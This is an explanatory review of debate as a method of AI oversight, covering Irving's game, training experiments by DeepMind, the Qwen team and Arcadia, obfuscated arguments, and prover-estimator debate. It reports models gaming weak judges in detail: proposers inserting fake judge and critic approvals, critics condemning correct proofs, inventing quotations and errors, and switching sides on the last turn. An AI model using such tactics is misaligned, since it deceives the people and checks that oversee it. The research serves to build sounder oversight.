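A counting problem shows how a weak judge could check a claim that it could never work out alone. Suppose a player claims that there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168, and that 95 of them are below 500. Since the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too. The count below 500 is correct, but the player's total implies 74 primes in the upper half, where there are 73. The opponent challenges that half, the player splits it again, and after about ten splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add up the counts and test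 whether that number is prime. If the player had told the truth from the start, the opponent would have had no false count to challenge.

Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. A judge that only has time for a quick check of an answer can handle problems in the class NP. If the same judge watches a debate between perfect players, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger, which includes perfect play in many board games.

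The proof assumes that the judge gets the last small step right. Irving and colleagues expected debate to work above some threshold of judging ability, but they did not know whether people reach it, since people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. They suggested that if each new statement still swings the judge's opinion at the end of a debate, the method isn't working. They also warned that the order of turns might favour one player, and their remedies included having both players make their statements simultaneously and playing each debate twice, with the players switching places.

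Their one experiment already included lies that exploited the judge. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing its pixels, six in all, to an image classifier that acted as the judge. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The right digit won for 88.9% of the images, whereas the classifier recognised only 59.4% of them from six random pixels. Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The programs could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest one could not point out a blank spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

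Arnesen, Rein and Michael later trained language models to debate questions about short stories (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). The judge, another model, could read only the parts of the story that the players quoted. Its accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the players improved, but not when the researchers trained a single player to persuade it without an opponent. Rebuttals seem to have added little, since the judge was right in 77% of debates and in 75% of cases when neither player had seen the other's arguments. The researchers assigned the players their answers, so one player always had to defend a wrong answer. The experiment therefore could not show that debate teaches a model to give better answers.

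### Better answers and worse verdicts

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the model chose its own answers. The answers became more accurate, but the critic that argued against them learned to exploit the judge.

A proposer solved a competition mathematics problem, a critic commented on the solution, and a judge decided whether the solution was valid. The critic won if the judge rejected it. The proposer and critic were both copies of the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B in some runs and the same Qwen model in others, and it never saw the answer key.

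In the two-turn protocol, the proposer gave its solution and the critic replied. The four-turn protocol added a rebuttal from the proposer and a final response from the critic. For comparison, the researchers also trained the model twice without an opponent. They expected the best possible result from the run where the reward came from the answer key, and the worst from the run where the proposer only had to convince the judge.

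Proposals became more accurate in every run. With the weaker judge, both debate protocols finished between the two single-player runs, as the researchers had hoped. With the stronger judge, the runs were hard to tell apart, probably because that judge could recognise almost every correct solution from the start.

At the same time, the share of correct verdicts in the four-turn run with the weaker judge fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected correct proposals increasingly often. The stronger judge's false rejection rate also rose, but more slowly and by less.

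A judge that gets worse in this way can still be useful for training the proposer, as long as correct proposals win more often than wrong ones. The researchers ran eight debates on each question and compared each proposer's reward with the average of the eight. Suppose nine in ten proposals are correct. A judge that rejects 10% of the correct ones and accepts 30% of the wrong ones gives the right verdict 88% of the time. If the critic's attacks lead it to reject 70% of the correct ones and accept only 5% of the wrong ones, it is right only about 37% of the time. But a correct proposal still wins 30% of its debates and a wrong one only 5%, so the proposer still earns more reward on average by being correct.

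The gap that Gupta and Joshi describe has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.25, so learning would be slower. Learning would almost stop if the judge rejected 98% of correct proposals and every wrong one. In a group of eight correct proposals, all eight would then lose about 85% of the time, leaving no wins to compare with the losses.

### How the critics won

The researchers read the debates and found that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotional language. It repeatedly said that the solution was incomplete or fell short of a proper proof, whether or not it contained an error, and the weaker judge usually accepted these objections.

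In the four-turn protocol, the critic also learned to say at first that the proposal looked correct, then declare it wrong in the final turn. By then the proposer had used its only rebuttal, so it could not respond.

When the proposal was correct, these wins were referee manipulation. The researchers attributed them to two rules of the game and expected other models to behave similarly. The critic was rewarded only when the judge rejected the proposal, so it had no incentive to admit that a solution was right. It also spoke last in both protocols.

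The original debate game offered some protection against the first problem, because both players could give the same answer and compete to support it best. A critic rewarded for rejections can't do this, so when the proposal is correct, the critic can win only if the judge makes a mistake. As the proposer improves, a larger share of its proposals are correct, and the critic gets more practice at arguing against correct work.

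The researchers suggested a large penalty for the critic whenever the proposer can show that an objection is spurious. But someone must decide which objections are spurious, and if that is the same judge, the critic may be able to fool it about this too. The researchers also suggested simultaneous closing statements, so that neither side would have the last word. This would prevent the late change of sides but would still not reward the critic for honesty. The researchers did not know whether such repairs would produce a sound game or only subtler failures.

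They also cautioned against reading too much into the rise in accuracy. The published curves came from a single random seed and one collection of problems. The team had put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the single-player comparison, and had not tested a critic that stayed fixed while the proposer learned. Kenton and colleagues added that the model could already solve most of the problems and that the team had weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to work within that limit.

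The critic's behaviour is better supported, since it appeared with both judges. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, critics also won almost every debate by writing at great length, until the researchers imposed a word limit.

### Choosing the best of many arguments

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many arguments and selecting the most successful ones, without changing the model. It did this because training runs are expensive and it can be hard to tell which part of a debate produced a result. For each question, the group generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest debates, 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each debate's score was the probability that the judge would answer "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct.

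The group first calculates the score each solution would have left if the critic drew, for example, ten critiques and used the most damaging one. It then calculates which of several solutions the proposer would choose by taking the highest remaining score. Drawing more critiques imitates a better-trained critic, and drawing more solutions imitates a better-trained proposer. Finally, the group checks how often the chosen solution is correct.

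A made-up case with two solutions and two critiques of each shows what this can change:

| Solution | Score with no critic | Score after weaker critique | Score after stronger critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Correct | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Without a critic, the proposer chooses the wrong solution. If the critic picks a critique at random, the average scores are 0.4 for the wrong solution and 0.6 for the correct one, so the proposer chooses the correct one. If the critic always uses its stronger critique, the scores fall to 0.1 and 0.5, and the proposer still chooses the correct one. Adding a critic can therefore improve the answers even when making the critic more effective doesn't improve them further.

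The group used 28 questions from three sets: programming problems, visual puzzles with coloured grids, and theorems to prove in the proof-checking language Lean. It chose questions that the main player, Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved only some of the time. The main judge was a weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B.

On the programming problems, selecting solutions by a weak judge's score alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. On the grid puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic lowered the win rate and raised accuracy on the programming problems and the Lean theorems. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles but lowered it on the theorems.

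Arcadia Alignment also tested whether debate helped merely because it used more text, by giving a lone proposer more room to think. Debate still did better on the programming problems and the puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on the theorems.

Selecting the best critiques did not significantly change accuracy on any of the three sets, though with so few questions, the experiment could have missed a small effect. In a follow-up analysis, the group found that most of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging the judge's scores over them. Picking the most damaging critique added little, except perhaps on the programming problems when the debate included a rebuttal.

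On individual questions, stronger critiques helped when the critic could find an input on which the program failed, and could hurt when no critique found one. In one published example, a program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point in a network. A weak critique tested the formula on a centre with two neighbours, calculated the right answer as 6, which matched the formula, and left the judge's score at 0.59. A stronger critique tested the same case, gave the right answer as 4 and reduced the score to zero.

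Both critiques got the arithmetic wrong. The first step always reaches one neighbour. Each further trip through the centre takes two steps and has an even chance of ending at the other neighbour, so the walk needs two such trips on average, and the right answer is 1 + 4 = 5. The formula was therefore wrong, and the judge was right to reject the program, but the objection that persuaded the judge contained a false figure. The judge had to answer in one word without working anything out, and it seems to have accepted the critic's figure without checking it.

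The lack of benefit from a stronger critic is consistent with the mathematics experiment. Selection can only choose among arguments the model already produces, whereas training can gradually build a habit that was rare at first. Selection also works on one question at a time, so it can't discover a tone that defeats the judge on every question. The group names this as a limitation. The group also told the critic not to concede, so even a randomly chosen critique was an attack, and the critic couldn't have learned to agree first and attack later.

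### Whether a wrong verdict matters if the answers improve

Trainers who want only a model that gives better answers can tolerate many wrong verdicts, because the debate is a training exercise and the user sees only the proposal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds that accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a correct one, since it teaches the proposer that flawed reasoning is good enough, while a wrong rejection only withholds a reward. A harsh critic causes mostly wrong rejections.

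In their own tests, which involved no training, Elasky and colleagues compared debate with letting the proposer defend its answer alone. With three of five pairs of players and judges, debate lowered the false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the false rejection rate about the same. In those pairs, the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could, and the judge checked what the critic said. Debate brought no benefit in the other two pairs, where the critic had no such advantage and the judge mostly summarised the objection without checking it.

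But in a constant-sum game, a reward withheld from the proposer goes to the critic, so each false rejection rewards the critic for a false objection and makes the next one more likely. In self-play the same model learns both roles, so it may learn to give better answers and also become more willing to condemn correct work. That would matter if someone later used it to review code or check research. The mathematics experiment did not test for this.

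The researchers needed an answer key to tell that the proposals were improving. Debate is intended for tasks that lack one, where a rising rejection rate could mean that the proposals are getting worse or that the critic is getting better at fooling the judge. Trainers could tell the difference by regularly including questions with known answers, if the critic behaves the same way on those questions as on others.

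## Google DeepMind's comparison of training with and without an opponent

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a different team from the one that ran the Qwen experiment, trained a model on mathematics problems with known answers. They kept the answers out of the reward and used them only to measure accuracy. When the model trained alone, it learned to fool the judge, and its answers eventually got worse. When it also trained as a critic of its own solutions, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the model's answers stayed good. This worked only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write.

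### Four ways to train the same model

The player came from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class of models. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers did not update during training. They wanted a judge weaker than the player because they expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the training of the next. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge could solve about 66% of them on its own, and the player started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

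In training without an opponent, a proposer wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was correct. In training with an opponent, a critic replied to the solution before the judge decided. A longer version also let the proposer answer the critic. The researchers also trained a model with the answer key in place of the judge, to estimate the best possible result.

The judge voted eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest, so six votes out of eight earned the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model played both roles under different instructions. The judge and the other player saw its final text but not its private reasoning. Critiques and rebuttals had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and a player that exceeded the limit lost some of its reward.

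To train the model on a turn, the researchers kept the debate up to that point fixed, had the model write several versions of the turn, and continued the debate from each one to a verdict. In training with a critic, about half the games in each batch trained the proposer and the rest trained the critic.

### How closely the verdicts followed the truth

The share of correct verdicts is a poor measure of a judge when most solutions are correct, because a judge that approved everything would still be right most of the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient. It is 1 when every verdict is right, 0 when the verdicts have no relation to the truth and −1 when every verdict is wrong. Let a be the number of correct answers that the judge accepts, b the wrong answers it rejects, c the wrong answers it accepts and d the correct answers it rejects. Then:

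coefficient = (ab − cd) / √((a + c)(a + d)(b + c)(b + d))

A made-up example with 100 solutions, 75 of them correct, shows the difference between the two measures:

| Judge | Correct answers accepted (of 75) | Wrong answers accepted (of 25) | Share of verdicts that are right | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 68 | 5 | 88% | 0.69 |
| Easily fooled | 74 | 22 | 77% | 0.24 |
| Approves everything | 75 | 25 | 75% | 0 (by convention) |

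The easily fooled judge is still right 77% of the time, but it accepts nearly every wrong answer, so a proposer gains little by being correct. The coefficient also falls when a judge rejects too many correct answers, so it can reveal manipulation by a critic as well as by a proposer. Kenton and colleagues counted a falling coefficient as reward hacking.

### The proposer that wrote the judge's lines

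In lone training, the proposer's reward kept rising, but its accuracy rose and then fell. The coefficient fell steadily. The proposer began adding comments to its solutions written as if by the judge, or by a critic, although lone training had no critic. About 90% of its outputs contained these impersonations by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also wrote in a very authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

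In one published example, a boss puts nine letters, numbered in order, on top of a secretary's pile at various times of the day. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time and has typed letter 8 by lunch. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer reasoned that letter 9 would always come next and that any of the first seven letters might still be on the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. It then made up approving comments from the critic and the judge, called the problem an "Easy win" and repeated "To be rewarded" several times. The judge accepted the answer of 128.

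But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or letter 9 may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If letters 2 and 5 are left, the possible orders are 5-2, 9-5-2, 5-9-2 and 5-2-9. Counting this way for every set of remaining letters gives 704 orders. The proposer had put letter 9 first, but the judge described it as coming last and still approved the solution.

This win was referee manipulation, since the judge was instructed to accept only correct final answers. It is less clear which habit persuaded the judge. Kenton and colleagues' partly automated reading of the transcripts linked the impersonations to high rewards for wrong answers, but could not show that the impersonations caused those rewards.

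The tricks also carried over easily to new problems. The model did much better on problems it had trained on than on new ones when the answer key supplied the reward. This gap was much smaller when the judge supplied it, and grew much less when the number of training problems was cut to a fifth. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to the problem. If so, training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could teach a model to fool it on any problem.

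### What the critic changed

With a critic in the game, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, the proposer's reward rose less, and its accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it did not show the same hacking as the lone proposer late in training.

Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one and 77.3% with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues describe this as recovering 45% of the gap, which they calculate as follows:

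- gain from adding a critic: 74.74 − 72.63 = 2.11 percentage points
- gain from using the answer key: 77.30 − 72.63 = 4.67 percentage points
- share of the gap recovered: 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

The 45% is less certain than it looks because it draws on three runs without a critic and four with one, but only one run with the answer key. The lower end of the estimate for that run was 75.9%, which would mean the critic closed about two-thirds of the gap. The researchers put the probability that the critic improved the peak at 99.9%, but they call this overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

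The researchers reasonably consider the levelling off more important than the higher peak. They could find the peak of lone training only by checking against the answer key. Trainers without one would not know when to stop, and would lose accuracy by continuing. However, the proposer also learned more slowly in the runs with a critic. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, was a quarter of that in lone training, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. The slower pace may have delayed the hacking, so the critic may not be the only reason for the stability.

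Because a win rate in self-play can't show progress, the researchers also matched proposers against slightly earlier and later critics. Later proposers beat the same critic more often until about 40% of the way through training, while later critics did better against the same proposer until about 25%. After those points, neither side improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear cycles in which old strategies returned.

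Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did. It learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which the judge found convincing. It also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether a number should be real or complex. These quibbles sometimes won it a few votes but seldom a majority. In one published debate, the proposer calculated a minimum from a value that its variable could not take. The critic identified this mistake, and the judge agreed. In another, the critic claimed that a correct solution was inconsistent about sequences that begin with zero, but the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

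### The critic without a word limit

In the preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate because the judge favoured long texts. In a blog post about the work, Kenton and colleagues add that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. They think debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge unless trainers restrict the players. Their main result therefore supports only debate with a tightly restricted critic.

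The limit has a drawback, because a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain to a weak judge. It also didn't remove the problem entirely, as critics with 150 words used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, although the proposer's accuracy remained stable. According to the blog post, critics wrote in capitals and insisted that the judge must reject a solution because of its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

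In the blog post, Kenton and colleagues attribute the critic's strength to the order of play. The critic can adapt its attack to the solution it has read, whereas the proposer has to write a solution that will withstand any attack. They partly welcome this because it tests the proposer strictly. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth, and they accept that it may lie, since users would see only the proposer's first answer. Training the two roles as separate models would keep the critic's habits out of the model that people use, but it would double the memory needed.

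In another experiment, the researchers tested whether the critic could learn to be accurate by freezing the proposer and using the answer key to reward the critic. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones when the reward depended on its own assessment, but it improved only slowly when the reward depended on leading the judge to the right verdict. The judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the critic's arguments may have changed the judge's verdict too rarely.

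### A weaker judge and a right of reply

The researchers also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, so that it could rarely solve a problem itself. Without a critic, the proposer fooled this judge very quickly. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer reply to the critic helped more. With this rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with a critic but no rebuttal. The normal judge gained nothing from the rebuttal in early tests, probably because its verdicts were already reliable.

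The verdicts improved, but the players' behaviour did not. Without a rebuttal, the critic mostly bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question, and the weakened judge was easily swayed. When the proposer could reply, it wrote in capitals and made accusations of its own, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

A right of reply helps against an invented quotation because the proposer can point to what it actually wrote. The order of turns probably matters too. In the DeepMind version, the rebuttal ended the debate, so the critic could not change sides afterwards, as the critic did in the Qwen experiment.

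### When the reward contradicted the instructions

The standard instructions told the critic to be an honest broker and to confirm correct solutions. An alternative version told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution and never suggest that the solution was right. After training, both versions produced the same hostile critic. Confirming a correct solution lost the critic votes, so the reward trained it to stop doing so under either version.

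The reward also overrode some instructions to mislead. Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give a wrong answer and make it convincing. Its early attempts were clumsy, and one included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then raised its accuracy to about the same peak as under normal instructions, with or without a critic. With the weakened judge and no critic, the proposer learned to ignore the instruction over about the first 20% of training, then learned to fool the judge.

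Training did not correct a critic that had been instructed to mislead. With the weakened judge, it kept inventing arithmetic errors. The verdicts were worse than with a normal critic, though the proposer's peak accuracy was roughly the same. Correct solutions helped the proposer win, but they left the critic with no advantage in being honest. The researchers call this a mild test because a habit from earlier training may be harder to remove than an instruction.

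### Remedies that failed

Kenton and colleagues also tried to protect the judge without a critic. In one attempt, they had the judge choose the better of two solutions to the same problem, hoping that a correct solution would expose a wrong one. The proposer learned to fool the judge even faster, because the judge's choice depended on things other than correctness. In another attempt, they made the proposer divide its solution into short numbered steps to make it easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than in ordinary training without a critic. The researchers suspect that the formatting took up capacity the model needed for the mathematics.

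Early debate runs that allowed draws or used a frozen critic did no better than training without an opponent. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. This seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's selection experiment, in which stronger critiques brought no clear benefit. But a proposer in training can gradually learn a fixed critic's weaknesses and exploit them on every problem, and Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic may help only once this has begun. The DeepMind runs with a frozen critic were preliminary, so the question remains open.

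### Why the Qwen experiment came out differently

| | Qwen experiment | DeepMind experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Problems at the start | Model could already solve most | Model failed on about a third |
| Length of a critique | Up to several hundred words | Up to 50, 100 or 150 words |
| Last word | Critic | Critic, or proposer in the longer version |
| Judge's verdicts | Got much worse with the weaker judge | Held up much longer than without a critic |
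| Proposer's accuracy | Rose | Rose, then levelled off |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise that their problems were harder. The Qwen model had nearly mastered its problems as both proposer and critic, so it had little left to learn except persuasion. Kenton and colleagues also used more capable models and adjusted all of their parameters. But difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation. At the peak, about three-quarters of the Gemini proposer's answers were correct, so the critic also spent most of its time attacking correct ones.

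The Qwen researchers attributed their judge's failure to the critic's reward and to the critic speaking last. The shorter DeepMind version had both, yet its verdicts stayed reliable, so those features can't be enough on their own to make a judge unreliable. The word limit seems more important, because without one the DeepMind critic also overwhelmed its judge. Repeating the Qwen experiment with a 100-word limit would test this.

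With an unrestricted critic, the answers improved in the Qwen experiment but collapsed in DeepMind's. One possible reason for the difference is that the DeepMind critic won almost everywhere, leaving the proposer few wins to learn from, while the Qwen proposer may still have won often enough to learn.

### Beyond mathematics

All these results come from mathematics problems with checkable answers. On questions of taste or value, a judge can't use a calculation to decide between two convincing sides. The judge and the player were also similar models, and a person judging a much more capable AI might have quite different weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues can't yet explain why the critic kept the judge reliable, or why accuracy levelled off below that achieved with the answer key.

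Even within mathematics, the rules removed part of debate's theoretical advantage. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct answer. So even after the critic exposed a flaw, the judge might have had to solve the whole problem instead of checking one small step.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates about little-known scientific and technological developments, without training the players. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall may have been due to chance. Carro and colleagues call the DeepMind result promising but still consider the exploitation of judges an open problem.

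The theoretical paper *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) warns that a judge's errors can reduce accuracy disproportionately when a model learns through debate. It also finds that making the players opponents can work less well than having them cooperate. The closest thing to cooperation in the DeepMind experiments was the critic rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. It learned slowly, and its reward required an answer key, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

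## A debate game designed to make honesty win, and its first training test

The original debate game works only if the honest player can show the judge where a false argument goes wrong. If a player miscounts the primes below 1,000, for example, its opponent can count the primes in each half of the range and challenge the half that was miscounted. But people sometimes know that a conclusion is false without being able to tell which step is wrong. A dishonest debater can exploit this, and researchers have redesigned the game to prevent it.

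### Flaws that neither side can find

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI held debates between people about short physics puzzles. One puzzle asked what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a worse one. The team wanted judges confused by the physics to still choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that informal debates didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions or changed what they claimed to have meant by an ambiguous phrase.

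The team then made each round focus on one disputed claim and let debaters question an opponent's teammate who had not seen the later part of the debate, so anyone who changed the meaning of a phrase risked being contradicted. These rules helped, but *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described a tactic that still worked, called the obfuscated argument. Such an argument contains a few false steps among so many true ones that checking steps at random is unlikely to find a flaw. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the false steps are.

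Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim, F. The debater picks a statement, A, that neither side can settle and that is as likely to be true as false, then makes two claims: "A is true" and "if A is true, F is true". Together they would prove F, so one of them must be false. If A is true, the "if" claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, but the "if" claim is true, because in logic an "if" claim with a false condition counts as true. The honest debater can only guess which to challenge. Barnes and Christiano show that the dishonest debater can split each claim again in the same way, always leaving exactly one false claim. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a random challenge finds the false one about 0.1% of the time.

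The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones can also be long and depend on every step. Two honest arguments from the physics debates had about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument was written out. The largest gap between the two sides' probabilities for the final steps was 100% against 96%, so a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest debater.

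A debater who wins with an obfuscated argument has manipulated the referee, even if the judge rules correctly on the step it checks, because the false answer still wins. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying. But they gave no win rates and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so it is unclear how often the tactic would succeed.

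### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a game in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. A prover answers a yes-or-no question and supports the answer. In place of a critic, an estimator says how likely each claim is to be true. The game runs as follows:

1. The prover answers, and the estimator gives its probability that the right answer is yes.
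2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right. It also splits the claim into parts, with an agreed rule for how the parts decide the claim.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false parts. Under the agreed rule, these imply a new probability for the claim. The prover gains if the new figure differs from the old one in the direction it predicted, and loses if the difference goes the other way.
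4. The prover chooses the part on which it thinks the estimator is most wrong, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for that part.
5. Once a part is simple enough, a trusted check settles it. In the theory this is a person's judgment. The prover gains or loses according to the estimator's remaining error.

The prover also earns a small opening reward that increases with the probability the estimator assigns to its answer. The game is zero-sum, and the stakes rise each round, so an estimator that is caught late loses more than it gained by lying earlier.

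### A tree with three parts

Suppose the question is whether a drug works, and the agreed rule is that it works if at least two of three trials support it. There is one split before the trusted check. The opening reward has a weight of 0.25, the comparison after the split 0.5, and the final check 1. The table shows the prover's average rewards.

| Situation | Opening answer | After the split | Final check | Total |
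|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works, both players honest | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Drug works, estimator lies about the drug only | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Drug works, estimator lies about the trials too | 0.05 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Drug doesn't work, prover says it does | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top three rows, all three trials support the drug and the prover knows it. An honest estimator gives "yes" a probability of 1, which earns the prover 0.25 and leaves no errors to exploit. A lying estimator might give 0.2, which cuts the opening reward to 0.05. If it then tells the truth about the trials, the implied probability rises to 1, and the prover earns 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4.

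The estimator can avoid that jump by also lying about the trials. It has to claim an 80% chance that at least two of them fail to support the drug. The smallest such lie splits the 80% evenly among the three possible pairs of failing trials, which leaves each trial with a 0.47 probability of supporting the drug. The prover then picks any trial, says that its probability is too low, and gains 0.53 when the check finds that the trial supports the drug.

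In the bottom row, only one trial supports the drug, and neither player can tell which. The estimator can still determine that the answer is no, much as a quick test can show that a large number isn't prime without revealing its factors. It assigns "yes" a probability of 0 and gives each trial a one-third chance of being the only favourable one. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover gains nothing after the split. At the final check, the chosen trial supports the drug one time in three, as the estimator predicted, so the prover's bet averages zero in either direction. Against the same estimator, the prover would have gained 0.25 by answering no.

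### The guarantees and their conditions

The theory contains two guarantees. Completeness means that an honest prover can secure a minimum reward whatever the estimator does. Soundness means that a good enough estimator can keep a prover that often gives wrong answers below that minimum. If d is the number of splits in a row and ρ measures how strongly errors in the parts affect the whole claim:

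- honest prover's average reward ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)
- any prover's average reward ≤ (share of correct answers)/ρ^(d+1) + a margin

The margin shrinks as the estimator gets more computation. The example used ρ = 2 and d = 1, so the honest minimum is 0.25. A prover that is right on 60% of questions can get at most 0.15 plus the margin.

Completeness requires provability, meaning the prover can correctly answer the question and every part that might come up. It also requires stability, meaning that if the estimator's error on each part is at most ε, its error on the whole claim is at most ρ × ε. With three favourable trials, the lowest possible value of ρ is 1.5, so ρ = 2 is safe.

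Without stability, the estimator can benefit from lying. Suppose a claim holds only if all 100 of its parts are true, and they are. Under the weights in the example, the estimator can give the claim a probability of 0, then say that exactly one part is false and that each part is equally likely to be the false one. Each part then gets a probability of 0.99, and the estimator hasn't contradicted itself. The honest prover can win only 0.01 at the final check, compared with 0.25 if the estimator had been honest. Setting ρ to 100 restores the guarantee but lowers the honest minimum to 0.0001, a very weak training signal.

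Many of the honest physics arguments had this fragile form. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes praised the theory but said it did not solve the original examples. Irving agreed that researchers still need to test how often obfuscated arguments arise in practice. But soundness doesn't depend on stability. If no stable argument is available, the prover's reward should stay below the honest minimum, so trainers would at least know the method had failed.

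The final check is another weak point because the proof assumes that human judgment is correct. Irving acknowledged in the same discussion that systematic human biases could break the method. The game deals with flaws that the players can't find, but a player could still exploit a mistake that people reliably make on simple claims.

### An equilibrium that training may not reach

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the prover answers nearly all questions correctly in one kind of equilibrium, provided that stable, provable arguments are almost always available. In this equilibrium, the prover commits to a strategy, the estimator plays nearly its best response, and the prover can't do noticeably better by committing to a different strategy. They therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

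The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but it gives no practical way to train one. It builds the estimator by repeatedly correcting it against the right answers, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out would take far too much computation to find. The proof's upper limit on the estimator's size also grows more than eightfold with each extra part in a split.

A simpler debate game in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* shows how learning can go wrong even with a perfect judge. The proposer has to find the right answer and the argument that supports it, and it keeps any combination that wins. In the worst case, the critic loses every round whatever it does, so if trainers judge it only by its worst-case losses, every strategy looks equally good, including one that never challenges a wrong answer effectively. The proposer has a one-in-four chance of starting with a wrong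 answer and a weak argument, and against such a critic it then wins every round and never changes. Over 100 rounds, the proposer averages at least 25 wrong answers but no more than 1.5 losses. Counting only the losses that the critic could have avoided solves the problem in this example, reducing the average to at most 1.5 wrong answers.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) changes the rules so that honest play is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. The critic can win by showing that a claim depends too heavily on a few parts. Otherwise, it picks a part at random, with probabilities chosen to suit the agreed rule, and the debate continues there. Suppose a claim needs the support of most published papers, and the proposer says that two-thirds support it. If the claim is false, the proposer has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as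 support, so a random pick from the supposed supporters has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error. If the proposer instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn it, so the critic can object to the split itself.

The researchers argue that this kind of equilibrium is easier to reach in training because a player doesn't have to adapt to its opponent's strategy. But they also prove that fragile arguments still take a lot of work to check under any rules that treat human judgment as a black box, so better rules alone won't remove the need for stability.

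### The first training test

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report the first attempt to train language models on prover-estimator debate. Both players started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model with about a billion parameters. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. Two stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced the trusted human check, using a majority vote over several attempts.

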